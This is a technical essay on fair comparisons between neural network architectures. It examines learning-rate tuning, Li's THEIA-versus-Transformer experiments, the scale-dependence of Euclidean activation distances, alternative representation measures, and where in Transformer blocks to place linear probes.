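*Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares its two architectures symmetrically. It trained each one three times at each of the same four learning rates, then selected the rate with the lowest average error on a separate set of tasks, separately for each architecture. Final training started from scratch on newly generated data, so that a lucky trial run could not count as a result. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) applies the same principle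 to the choice of optimiser, giving every method in its main experiments the same search space and tuning budget.

Trying the same list of learning rates on every architecture doesn't always make a comparison fair. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Transformer designs at about 400 million parameters and tried four learning rates for each. LayerNorm Scaling, a design that shrinks sublayer inputs more in deeper layers, needed its own list because its best rate, 0.01, was twice the highest rate on the list for the other nine.

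It is hard to guess how much a symmetric comparison would change Li's ratio, but research on optimisers offers a precedent. Several new optimisers were claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) attributed part of this speedup to unequal tuning. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the fastest optimisers were 1.4 times faster at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Li's ratio is much larger and would probably not vanish in the same way, but it comes from a single, very small scale.

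With seed 42, THEIA met the full rule after 100 epochs and 9.24 minutes, while the tuned Transformer reached 99.9% overall after 84 epochs and 41.7 minutes. THEIA was faster in this run because passing an example through a few small MLPs takes less computation than passing it through eight layers of attention, and each epoch took the Transformer more than five times as long. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that THEIA learns from fewer examples.

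### How identical settings can handicap one network

Giving both networks identical settings can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits one network can stop another from learning at all. Li's results contain two examples.

One of the eight default Transformer runs, seed 123, had not met the stopping rule after 150 epochs. With the standard Transformer recipe, the same seed reached 99.9% after 73 epochs. Someone who ran only this seed at the default settings might have concluded that the Transformer could not learn the task reliably.

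The other example comes from a later experiment with longer chains of reasoning, where Li trained every network at a learning rate of 0.001. The post-norm Transformer stayed at about 43% accuracy, roughly what it would score by always guessing the most common verdict, and several random restarts did not help. A pre-norm Transformer of nearly the same size reached 99.92%. Because the post-norm network had learned essentially the same logic task at a learning rate of 0.0005, Li attributes the failure to the shared rate and used the pre-norm network as the baseline.

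Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect in a language model called MoDA, in which each layer can also attend to the outputs of earlier layers. At a shared learning rate of 0.002, the post-norm version's validation loss was 1.08 higher than the pre-norm version's (3.842 against 2.764). With each version at its own best learning rate, the gap was only 0.15. Pre-norm is better in both comparisons, but using a shared rate makes its lead look about seven times as large.

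Different architectures often have different best learning rates. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, trained models of about equal size on the same data with the same batch size. With AdamW, standard attention did best at 0.0003, while the recurrent alternatives did best at 0.001. They warn that using a single default rate can make an architecture look inferior when the problem is only its settings. Other parts of a training recipe also affect architectures differently. Across 190 pairs of image classifiers, *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) found an average rank correlation of only 0.46 between the recipe changes that helped one architecture and those that helped the other.

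Mistakes of this kind have affected earlier comparisons of architectures. In studies from 2023 and 2024, recurrent models did poorly at recalling or copying earlier parts of a sequence, which seemed to show a limit of the architecture. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) repeated the tests with many more learning rates. Mamba, a recurrent model, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow range that the 2023 study's coarser list could miss, while attention worked across a wide range. With the finer list, Mamba could recall items from sequences much longer than its vectors were wide, which the earlier work had suggested was impossible for recurrent models. The poor results in the earlier studies were therefore largely due to difficulty in training the models.

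### Chains of 500 steps

Li's experiment with longer chains tests whether a network trained on short chains of reasoning can handle much longer ones. Chains of ordinary logical operations would be a poor test, because a single absorbing value, such as a False in a chain of ANDs, settles the answer. Li therefore used a running total that every step can change:

new total = (old total + verdict) mod 3.

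At each step, one network computes a verdict, and a tiny second network adds it to the total. The first network learns single steps, then the second learns to add, and finally both train together on chains of five steps. In this last phase, the pipeline rounds the total to 0, 1 or 2 after each step so that small numerical errors can't build up. Li then tested the networks on chains of up to 500 steps.

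| Verdict network | Parameters | Accuracy after 500 steps | Runs at 99% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEIA | 1.51 million | 99.96% | 5 of 5 |
| Pre-norm Transformer | 3.58 million | 99.24% | 3 of 5 |
| Residual MLP, 8 blocks (two versions) | about 2.8 million | 98.0% in both | 2 of 10 |
| Residual MLP, 4 blocks (two versions) | about 2.8 million | 86.2% and 87.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Flat MLP, large | 2.75 million | 33.4% | 0 of 5 |
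| Flat MLP, small | 0.80 million | 33.6% | 0 of 5 |

A flat MLP receives all inputs at once and has no modules. A residual MLP adds each block's output to a running sum, as a Transformer does. THEIA did best although it was smaller than every network except the small flat MLP, so parameter count can't explain its lead. One of THEIA's five runs needed a restart, which roughly doubled the training needed for that run's first phase.

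The poor scores of the flat MLPs are weaker evidence about architecture than they look. After the first phase, the large one computed single verdicts with 99.90% accuracy. After the last phase it scored only 76.9% on chains of five steps, the length it had just trained on. Suppose that it now gives a wrong verdict with probability *e* at each step, and that both wrong answers are equally likely. The chance of a correct total after *n* steps is then

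1/3 + (2/3)(1 − 1.5*e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 5.5%, this gives 76.7% after 5 steps, 61.5% after 10 and 34.2% after 50. Li measured 76.9%, 61.9% and 34.4%. The network therefore lost accuracy on long chains because the last training phase had damaged its ability to compute single verdicts, and the errors accumulated with each step.

That failure resembles the post-norm Transformer's and could have a similar cause. Li trained all the networks under one protocol, which had been partly adapted to THEIA. Early versions of the last phase were unstable, so Li replaced THEIA's output head and then gave every other network the new one. When one Transformer design failed, Li also replaced it with one that worked. By Li's criterion, a flat MLP that stayed above 99% with a different learning rate in the last phase would refute the claim that flat networks cannot sustain long chains. For now, the experiment shows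 that under this protocol THEIA and the pre-norm Transformer are robust and the flat MLPs are not.

### Which matching rule supports which claim

Since a researcher can seldom match everything at once, what to match depends on the claim.

| Matched quantity | Claim it can support | Li's main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | One design does more with a model of the same size | The Transformer has 32% more |
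| Compute | One design learns more for the same cost | Not matched |
| Data | One design learns more from the same examples | Same number of examples, different numbers of epochs |
| Recipe | The designs differ under this recipe | Not matched |
| Final loss or accuracy | Equally capable networks differ inside | Matched to within 0.02 points |

Networks with the same number of parameters can still differ in depth and width. On a copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared two versions of Mamba with 150 million parameters each. The version with 24 layers scored 16%, while the one with 12 wider layers scored 100%. A Transformer of the same size also scored 100%, so whether Mamba appears to match the Transformer on this task depends on the shape chosen. In mixture-of-experts models, researchers also have to decide which parameters to count.

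Matching compute can change which design looks best. In Cerruti and colleagues' main comparison, the model with the lowest loss after equal numbers of tokens trained at 71% of the speed of the fastest one, so the order might be different after equal training time. Li's speed ratios compare how long each network takes to reach a fixed accuracy, which depends on the hardware and the efficiency of the code as well as on the architecture.

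For probing, final accuracy is the most important thing to match, because we would expect a difference in how well probes read the verdict if only one network had solved the task. Li's comparison matches accuracy well, since both networks are almost perfect and both stopped training soon after they reached the same threshold. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the architecture caused the remaining differences inside the networks, because the same architecture trained with two different recipes could also reach that accuracy in different ways.

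Li also designed the task's four parts and THEIA's four engines together, so THEIA has built-in task structure that the Transformer has to learn. No choice of model size or training recipe can remove this advantage. Li accepts that the results therefore apply to tasks whose parts match the network's modules, and are not a general comparison of modular and unified networks.

### Would the Transformer's profile survive tuning?

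The Transformer's verdict profile comes from the post-norm network at its default settings. Li did not probe the tuned version or the pre-norm network from the chain experiment, but acknowledges this and limits the claim about different strategies to the default post-norm network.

Tuning could plausibly matter. Wang and colleagues measured the angle between a model's activations at different depths, which shows how much the layers in between change them. They report that the learning rate significantly affects what a model represents, and that the results for LayerNorm Scaling in particular depended on the rate. They therefore used a single rate of 0.002 to compare the ten designs on this measurement. This was a fifth of LayerNorm Scaling's best rate, and they had to exclude another design, DeepNorm, because its training broke down. Using each design's best rate would have kept all ten,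 but differences in learning rate could then have caused some of the differences between layers.

The way layers connect also matters. In 32-layer models, Wang and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much this changed what each later layer added. Excluding the first quarter of the network, they counted the pairs in which skipping the earlier layer strongly affected the later one. These made up about 1% of pairs in a standard pre-norm Transformer, about 7% in a design with four residual streams, and about 16% in one where each sublayer draws on a learned mixture of all earlier outputs. The three designs had the same best learning rate, so the rate can't explain these differences.

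These measurements show that settings and connections can change a layer-by-layer comparison. None of them is a probe accuracy or comes from a logic task, so they don't show that the Transformer's verdict would become readable at a different layer.

A different training recipe is more likely to change the probing results for the Transformer than for THEIA. At THEIA's first three boundaries, the wiring limits how well any probe can read the verdict, so a better recipe could not raise those scores much. No similar limit fixes the Transformer's jump in accuracy at layer 4. Accuracy at layer 3 varied noticeably between copies that differed only in their random seed, and a new recipe could well move the jump by a layer or two. Li's standard set of five seeds includes seed 123, so the run that failed to meet the stopping rule may be among the five that Li probed. If it is, it must have been close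 to solving the task, because probes on the last layers were almost perfect in all five copies.

Li has already trained the tuned Transformer, so probing it next would take little extra work. If the verdict still became readable at layer 4, the profile would at least hold across two recipes. If the jump moved to another layer, its exact position would reflect the recipe more than the Transformer architecture. A broader test would be to probe both architectures under several recipes that all reach the same accuracy, and to attribute a difference to architecture only if it is larger than the differences between recipes.

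## Why Euclidean distances between activations are not comparable across architectures

Besides probe accuracy, Li used a second measure to compare THEIA with the Transformer. At each probing site, Li averaged the activations of all examples whose verdict is False, did the same for True, and took the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between these two class centres. The averages over five trained copies of each network were:

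| Network | Probing site | Distance between class centres |
|---|---|---|
| THEIA | Arithmetic | 0.146 |
| THEIA | Order | 3.13 |
| THEIA | Set | 5.97 |
| THEIA | Logic | 272.7 |
| Transformer | Input embedding | 0.381 |
| Transformer | Layer 1 | 0.224 |
| Transformer | Layer 2 | 0.342 |
| Transformer | Layer 3 | 1.31 |
| Transformer | Layer 4 | 8.32 |
| Transformer | Layers 5 to 8 | 13.1, 14.5, 14.8, 16.0 |

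From the first site to the last, the distance grows 1,898-fold in THEIA and 42-fold in the Transformer. (The figure for THEIA is the mean of five ratios, one per copy. Dividing the averages in the table gives about 1,868.)

Li warns against comparing the raw distances because the two networks differ in width and activation scale. Li still uses the growth in distance within each network to measure how it commits to a verdict, and treats the Transformer's dip at layer 1 and later growth as part of a distinct trajectory. But the growth ratios are as arbitrary as the distances, because in both networks we can change them to almost any value without changing the answers.

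### Rescaling a network without changing its output

In symbols, LayerNorm with a learned scale (or gain) *g* and shift *b* is

LN(*h*) = *g* · (*h* − *m*)/√(*s*² + *ε*) + *b*,

where *m* and *s* are the vector's mean and standard deviation, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying *h* by a positive number *α* multiplies both *m* and *s* by *α*, so

LN(*αh*) = *g* · (*h* − *m*)/√(*s*² + *ε*/*α*²) + *b*.

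The two results differ only in the *ε* term, which is negligible as long as the variance *s*² is much larger than it.

In a pre-norm Transformer, every sublayer reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, and so does the output layer. Suppose we multiply the embeddings by *α*, along with the weights and biases through which each sublayer writes to the stream. The stream then starts at *α* times its old value. Each sublayer still receives the same normalised input, and adds *α* times what it used to add:

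*αh* + *αF*(LN(*αh*)) = *α*(*h* + *F*(LN(*h*))).

The stream is therefore *α* times its old value after every sublayer, and the final LayerNorm removes this factor, so the network's output does not change. But the distance between any two vectors in the stream is now ‖*αu* − *αv*‖ = *α*‖*u* − *v*‖, so every distance is multiplied by a factor we chose freely.

Suppose two networks each have a residual stream with two coordinates. The first represents a true example as (3, 1) and a false one as (1, 3), which are 2.83 apart. The second represents them as (300, 100) and (100, 300), which are 283 apart. LayerNorm turns the true example into (1, −1) and the false one into (−1, 1) in both networks, so the next block receives the same input in each.

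Li probed a post-norm Transformer, for which the argument is slightly different. In a post-norm network, each layer's output *h* comes directly from a LayerNorm. If we multiply that LayerNorm's gain and shift by *α*, the layer outputs *αh* instead. In the next sublayer, we then divide the weights that read *h* by *α* and multiply the weights and biases that write the result by *α*. The sum before the next LayerNorm is now *α* times its old value, and the LayerNorm removes the factor. Only one layer's output has changed, so each layer's scale can be chosen independently.

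This rescaling can make the Transformer's numbers match THEIA's without changing the Transformer's answers. Multiplying the layer 8 activations by *α* = 17, and dividing the weights that read from them by 17, changes the final distance to 273 and the growth ratio to about 715. Also shrinking the input embeddings to 38% of their size, with the weights that read from them scaled up to compensate, brings the initial distance to about 0.144 and the ratio to about 1,900.

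THEIA's activations can be rescaled in the same way. If the Logic Engine ends in a linear layer, doubling that layer's weights and biases and halving the head's input weights doubles the final distance without changing the output.

Nobody rescaled these networks, so the distances do reflect something that training produced. Scale matters during training even where it hardly matters afterwards. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out that a pre-norm model's forward computation depends mostly on the direction of a vector in the stream. But the gradient flowing back through the normalisation is proportional to 1/rms(*h*), where rms is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates. A rescaled network would therefore compute the same function but learn differently from then on. Differences in scale may reflect initial weights,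 optimisers and weight decay, but they are poor evidence about how a network represents True and False.

The growth ratios also depend on where they start. Starting the Transformer at layer 1 instead of the input embedding raises its ratio from 42 to about 72. Starting THEIA at Order instead of Arithmetic lowers its ratio from 1,868 to 87. THEIA's first distance is so small because true and false examples have nearly the same average activations before most of the inputs have arrived. If the averages were identical, the measured distance would be pure sampling noise, which with 50,000 examples (about 26% False and 33% True) would be around 1.2% of the typical distance between an example and its class centre. Dividing by such a small distance gives a ratio that mostly reflects how little input the first site has received.

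### Limits set by width and LayerNorm

Wider vectors tend to lie further apart. If two class centres differ by a typical amount *δ* in each of *d* coordinates, then

distance = √(*δ*² + *δ*² + … + *δ*²) = *δ*√*d*.

The Transformer has 192 coordinates to THEIA's 128, which alone would make its distances √(192/128) ≈ 1.22 times as large. However, THEIA's final distance is 17 times the Transformer's. Dividing each distance by √*d* gives a typical difference per coordinate of 24.1 in THEIA and 1.16 in the Transformer, which increases the ratio to about 21. This correction assumes that the difference is spread over all coordinates. If it is concentrated in a few, adding more coordinates does not increase the distance.

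LayerNorm has a much stronger effect. When the gain is 1 and the shift is 0, its output has mean 0 and mean square 1, so its squared length is *d*. All outputs therefore lie on a sphere of radius √*d*, and no two are more than 2√*d* apart. The same limit applies to class centres, which are averages of these outputs and lie inside the sphere. It also applies if a researcher averages over tokens first. Adding a shift moves all the points together and leaves the distances unchanged.

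For a width of 192, the limit is 2√192 ≈ 27.7. Three equidistant classes can be at most √3 · √192 ≈ 24.0 apart. The Transformer's final distance of 16.0 is more than half of either limit. Starting from 0.381, the distance in a post-norm network with unit gains could grow at most 73-fold, however well the network separated the verdicts. Learned gains can raise the limit, but 1,898-fold growth would require a gain of at least 26 in some coordinate.

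For a width of 128, the limit is 22.6. THEIA's distance at the Logic boundary is 12 times that, so the Logic Engine's output can't come directly from a LayerNorm with gains near 1. This fits Li's description, which places LayerNorm in the bridges and the output head. The distances at the other three boundaries are below 22.6, so we can't tell from them whether those outputs are normalised.

The output head makes the large final distance even less meaningful. It applies a linear layer, a smooth nonlinearity called GELU and a LayerNorm, then compares the result with the three reference vectors by angle. For inputs as large as the Logic Engine's, these steps discard nearly all information about size. This may also explain why the vectors became so large. When the loss doesn't depend on the size of a set of weights, the gradient is perpendicular to them, so each plain gradient step makes them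 slightly longer and only weight decay shrinks them.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the Transformer's contraction at layer 1, where the distance falls by 41%. Li mentions that post-norm normalisation may contribute to it. The first LayerNorm rescales the embeddings, whatever their original size, so rescaling alone could account for the entire fall. The verdict probe became slightly more accurate over the same step.

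### Why activation scales differ between networks

The placement of normalisation affects how activations grow with depth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained language models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters with three placements and measured the variance of their hidden states. Besides pre-norm and post-norm, they tested a design that normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer:

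*h*′ = *h* + Norm(*F*(Norm(*h*))).

They call it Peri-LN, and the language models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use it.

In the post-norm models, the variance stayed roughly constant with depth. In the pre-norm models, it grew about linearly at initialisation but exponentially after training. In Peri-LN, each sublayer adds an output of roughly fixed variance *β*, so

Var(*h*′) ≈ Var(*h*) + *β*,

and the variance grows about linearly. These patterns lead to very different distances. Suppose that a model has 48 sublayers and that the variance starts at 1. If each sublayer adds 1, the final vectors are 7 times as large as the first ones. If each sublayer instead increases the variance by 20%, they are about 80 times as large. Two classes whose directions never changed would appear to move apart by those factors.

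Kim and colleagues' results also show that size and direction can give opposite impressions. Hidden states grew fastest in the pre-norm models, but the trained pre-norm models also had the most similar hidden states across layers when compared by angle. The researchers suggest that the stream becomes so large that each later sublayer changes its direction only slightly.

Scale can also differ greatly between the coordinates of one vector. A few coordinates in a trained Transformer often have values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, usually at a single token such as the first. McClendon and colleagues cite a common definition of these *massive activations*: an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. If two vectors differ by 1 in each of 1,000 ordinary coordinates and by 1,000 in one massive coordinate, the massive coordinate contributes 99.9% of the squared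 distance.

Massive activations vary little between inputs, so they largely cancel when a researcher compares class centres at one fixed token. Averaging over all tokens prevents this cancellation when sentences differ in length. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other tokens have values near 0, the average is about 100 for a ten-token sentence and 50 for a twenty-token sentence. The distance between two sets of sentences may then mostly reflect their difference in length.

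Deleting the largest coordinates requires finding them again in each network. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of the language model Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed, and found that no two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates.

Training settings also affect activation size. Starting from a checkpoint near the peak of activation size, McClendon and colleagues continued training a small model with and without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under a decaying one. The peak size of the massive activation scaled roughly as 1/√*λ*, where *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, so quartering *λ* would roughly double the peak. These were pre-norm language models, so the numbers don't carry over to Li's networks,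 but the results show that a training setting alone can give two copies of one architecture different activation scales.

### Measures that do not depend on scale

Several measures avoid the arbitrary scale, but each has weaknesses. In the table, a "linear map" is one that can be undone, so it loses no information.

| Measure | Unchanged by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Shifts, rotations | Depends on scale and width |
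| Cosine similarity | Rotations, overall scale | Depends on the origin |
| Distance divided by within-class spread | Shifts, rotations, overall scale | Counts irrelevant variation |
| Mahalanobis distance | Shifts, all linear maps | Needs a reliable covariance estimate |
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, overall scale | Large-variance directions dominate |
| Neighbour ranks | Shifts, rotations, overall scale | A few large coordinates can determine the neighbours |
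| Accuracy of the best linear probe | Shifts, all linear maps | Stops rising at 100% |

**Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, *u*·*v*/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). Between the false and true centres in THEIA, it falls from 0.999 at Arithmetic to 0.923, 0.663 and finally −0.402 at Logic. The last value is close to −0.5, which is the cosine between each pair of vectors when three vectors point as far apart as possible.

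These cosines let us estimate how much of THEIA's growth in distance comes from longer vectors. If both centres have length *r*, the distance between them is *r*√(2(1 − cos)). The implied lengths are about 3.3 at Arithmetic, 8.0 at Order, 7.3 at Set and 163 at Logic. The total growth of about 1,868-fold splits into a factor of about 50 for length and 37 for angle. This split is rough, since rounding in the 0.999 cosine alone allows an angle factor anywhere from 31 to 53. It is clearer at the last boundary, where the distance grows 46-fold from Set to Logic and the angle explains only a factor of 2.

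Cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies. In the two-coordinate example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, but after LayerNorm subtracts their means, the cosine is −1. Adding 98 to every coordinate of the original vectors gives (101, 99) and (99, 101), which have a cosine of 0.9998, although the distance between them is unchanged. THEIA's cosine of 0.999 at Arithmetic therefore doesn't by itself show that the classes are hard to tell apart there. It could also come from a large component that all examples share, such as a massive activation.

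A property can also become decodable long before the angles between classes widen. Gong, Gu and colleagues (*When Does Depth Help?*, 2026) studied TabPFN-3, a Transformer that classifies rows of a table using labelled rows in its input. They measured the cosine between each new row's activation and the centre of every class, then recorded the gap between the two highest values. Across 105 datasets with more than two classes, this gap widened mainly near the end of the 24 layers, but a linear probe could already read the class well by layer 2. Similarly, Euclidean distance in Li's Transformer nearly doubles between layers 4 and 8, although the verdict probe is already almost perfect at layer 4. The later growth in separation may make the final answer more robust.

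**Dividing by the within-class spread** measures the distance relative to how much examples of the same class differ. A simple version is ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖/*s*, where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the class centres and *s* is the typical distance of an example from its class centre. Changing the overall scale multiplies the distance and *s* by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But *s* also includes variation unrelated to the classes. THEIA's early engines carry the number *c*, which its Logic Engine mostly discards. This shrinks *s* and raises the score, even if the verdict is no easier to read.

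**The Mahalanobis distance** corrects for this by measuring spread separately in every direction:

*D*² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂),

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of activations within a class. A large variation in *c* no longer matters unless it lies along the direction that separates the classes. If an invertible matrix *A* transforms all activations, the difference between the centres becomes *A*(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) and the covariance becomes *AΣA*ᵀ. The factors of *A* cancel, so *D* stays the same. When two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy is Φ(*D*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 2 corresponds to 84% and a distance of 6 to 99.9%, and *D* can keep growing after accuracy has levelled off.

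The hard part is estimating *Σ*, which has 8,256 separate entries for vectors of width 128 and 18,528 for width 192. The wider network therefore needs more examples for an equally good estimate. At post-norm sites, *Σ* also has no inverse, because the coordinates of a normalised vector sum to zero before the gain and shift, which leaves the activations with no variance in one direction. A researcher can remove that direction before inverting *Σ*. The other common remedy, adding a small constant to the diagonal of *Σ*, makes the result depend on scale again.

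**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares two whole sites instead of two classes. Run the same *n* examples through both networks and put the activations in matrices *X* and *Y*, with one row per example and the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is high when pairs of examples that are similar at one site are also similar at the other. The two sites can have different widths, which makes CKA attractive for comparing architectures.

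A few directions with large variance can dominate CKA. If two sites share one coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, and each also has 100 coordinates that are unrelated to the other site's and have a standard deviation of 1, their CKA exceeds 0.99999. A high score also doesn't show what the sites have in common. An early layer of the Transformer might match THEIA's Arithmetic Engine closely because both encode the input numbers, regardless of what either encodes about the verdict.

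Comparisons can use the ranks of distances, which depend only on their order, instead of the distances themselves. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained Transformers to memorise the connections in small networks of points, then tested whether points a few steps apart also had nearby activations. One of their measures is the rank correlation between the number of steps separating two points and the distance between their activations. It was 0.63 for networks with a mix of local links and random shortcuts but only 0.04 for simple loops, although the models memorised both almost perfectly. They also added ratio-based versions of their raw-distance measures, to rule out effects of arbitrary scaling of the hidden states. Scores based on raw differences between successive states, such as the smoothness and stability scores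 of state-space models, need a similar correction.

Nearest neighbours provide another measure that does not depend on scale. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare two encoders, in which tokens can attend in both directions, with two decoders, in which tokens attend only backwards. The study took each token's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how highly it ranked among the token's neighbours at another. Words such as "the" and "of" largely kept their first-layer neighbours in the encoders, but in the decoders' middle layers they lost more of those neighbours than other words did.

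Neighbour ranks remove the scale of the distances, but they do not determine which sites correspond across architectures. The comparison was still not fully symmetric. When Vallisa and colleagues related the ranks to a second measure, they used the last layer as the reference for encoders and the first layer for decoders. In the encoders, the comparison with the first layer changed abruptly at the start and then hardly varied.

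### When probe accuracy still depends on scale

Li describes probe accuracy as invariant to rescaling. This is true of the best possible linear probe, because a probe with weights *W*/*α* makes the same predictions on *αh* as a probe with weights *W* makes on *h*. But training does not always find the best probe, and two common practices make the measured accuracy depend on scale.

Regularisation makes a probe's results depend on the scale of the activations. It adds a penalty *λ*‖*W*‖² to the training loss to discourage large weights. If activations are *α* times as large, the same predictions need weights that are *α* times smaller, so the penalty is *α*² times smaller. For a probe's score to differ by 2 between the false and true centres, its weights need a length of at least 2 divided by the distance between the centres. This minimum length is 13.7 at THEIA's Arithmetic boundary and 0.0073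 at its Logic boundary, so the minimum penalty is about 3.5 million times as large at Arithmetic. With a fixed *λ*, the probe at Arithmetic might fail to use a weak signal because the weights it needs would be penalised too heavily.

Choosing the penalty separately at each site helps if the range of options is wide enough. In the current version of the paper, Li tried three penalty settings for the linear SVM, spanning a factor of 100. The penalty's effect depends on the square of the activation scale, so this range compensates for a tenfold difference in activation size, but the estimated lengths of THEIA's class centres differ by a factor of about 50. There is little sign that this distorted the results, since the linear probe almost reached its ceiling even at Arithmetic, where the class centres are shortest.

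Stopping the training early has a similar effect. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the activations by *α* also multiplies the gradient for the weights by *α*. The changed weights then act on activations that are *α* times as large, so each step changes the predictions *α*² times as much. A probe on activations ten times as large initially learns 100 times as fast, or becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high. Optimisers of the Adam family, which adjust for gradient size, only reduce this factor to about *α*. After a fixed number of steps, a probe on small activations may therefore score worse only because it has not finished training.

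The usual solution is to standardise the features. For each coordinate, the researcher subtracts the mean over the probe's training examples and divides by the standard deviation, then uses the same mean and standard deviation for the test examples. This gives every coordinate the same typical size, regardless of the activation scale, the LayerNorm gains or the massive activations. Li did this for the probes that tested whether THEIA's early engines contain the logical operator. Reading activations just after a normalisation step equalises their overall scale, but coordinates can still differ in scale from one another.

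Standardisation magnifies coordinates that barely vary, which may contain mostly noise. It also depends on the basis, so rotating the activations first could change a regularised probe's score. It is still a sensible default when comparing networks, provided that the probe's regularisation penalty and number of training steps are also adequate at every site.

### Layer-mixing weights in BERT and XLNet

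Researchers have drawn a wrong conclusion from activation scale before. In a popular method from 2019, a single probe reads a weighted sum of all layers,

*a*₀*h*₀ + *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ,

and learns the weights *a* together with the classifier. Many studies took a large weight to mean that the layer had much of the relevant information. Using this method, Toshniwal and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the language model XLNet relied heavily on its input embeddings for coreference, the task of deciding which expressions refer to the same thing.

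*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) measured the lengths of the vectors at each layer. The lengths were similar throughout BERT, but XLNet's embedding vectors were far shorter than the vectors at all its other layers. A layer with vectors a tenth as long needs a weight ten times as large to contribute equally to the weighted sum of layers, so the large weight on XLNet's embeddings may only have compensated for their short length. Normalising the vectors before summing them removes this effect, and the paper reports results with this correction.

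The main comparison dropped the mixing weights and probed each layer separately. The score, called compression, is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without the activations, divided by the number needed with a probe that uses them. A score of 1 means that the activations don't help. On labelling the grammatical relation between two words, XLNet's embeddings scored 5.0, the lowest of its 13 probing sites, and its sixth layer scored the highest at 14.1. BERT peaked at layer 8 with 15.3. XLNet's linguistic information is in earlier layers than BERT's, but it is not concentrated in the embeddings.

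This method is a clear improvement because one layer's score no longer depends on how long the other layers' vectors are, but it may not remove the effect of scale entirely. The method trains the probe on larger and larger portions of the data and adds up its errors along the way, so probes that learn quickly score better. Since probes tend to learn more slowly from small activations, XLNet's short embedding vectors could still have lowered the embedding layer's score somewhat. Standardising each layer's activations before probing would test this.

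## What counts as a layer inside Transformers and looped models

Most depth profiles of Transformers have one point per layer, taken from the residual stream at the end of each block. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared language models of several architectures this way, plotting performance against percentage depth because the models have different numbers of layers. In Transformers and in the recurrent model Mamba, vectors from middle layers worked better than vectors from the last layer for tasks such as text classification.

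Conclusions from layer-wise probing can change with where in each block one probes and how one measures depth. A Transformer block contains several places to probe, and they give different results. Some Transformers also run the same blocks many times, so percentage depth depends on whether each repeat counts as a separate layer.

### Eight probing sites in one block

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight sites in every block of nine language models. The models belong to the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families and have between 1 and 12 billion parameters. In order of computation, the sites are:

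| Site | Content |
|---|---|
| LN1 | The incoming residual stream, normalised |
| MHA | The output of attention |
| RC1 | The stream after attention has added its output |
| LN2 | RC1, normalised |
| FC1 | The first linear layer of the feedforward network |
| Act | The feedforward network's hidden vector after its nonlinearity |
| FC2 | The output of the feedforward network |
| RC2 | The stream at the end of the block |

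At each site, the study averaged each text's token vectors, leaving out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. It then trained linear probes on 24 text classification tasks covering 31 languages, for a total of over 54,000 evaluations. Depth runs from 0% at the first block to 100% at the last, so 60% is the tenth of 16 blocks in Llama3 1B and the 29th of 48 in Gemma3 12B.

Their baseline is the final residual stream, RC2 at 100% depth. The gain at depth *ℓ* and site *m* is the difference in accuracy from this baseline:

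*g*(*ℓ*, *m*) = acc(*ℓ*, *m*) − acc(100, RC2).

They then define three maximum gains:

layer gain = max over *ℓ* of *g*(*ℓ*, RC2)

module gain = max over *m* of *g*(100, *m*)

joint gain = max over *ℓ* and *m* of *g*(*ℓ*, *m*)

"Module" here means a site within a block, not a module of a network like THEIA. A study with one site per block can find only the layer gain. In every model, the joint gain was larger than either of the other two, so searching only along the network's depth or only within its last block misses the best site.

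That site was LN2 in eight models and FC1 in Gemma3 4B. It was never the residual stream at the end of a block. As a fixed choice for all models, Odonnat and colleagues propose LN2 at 60% depth. The table shows average accuracy over the 24 tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Final residual stream | Residual stream at 60% | LN2 at 60% | Best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
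| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
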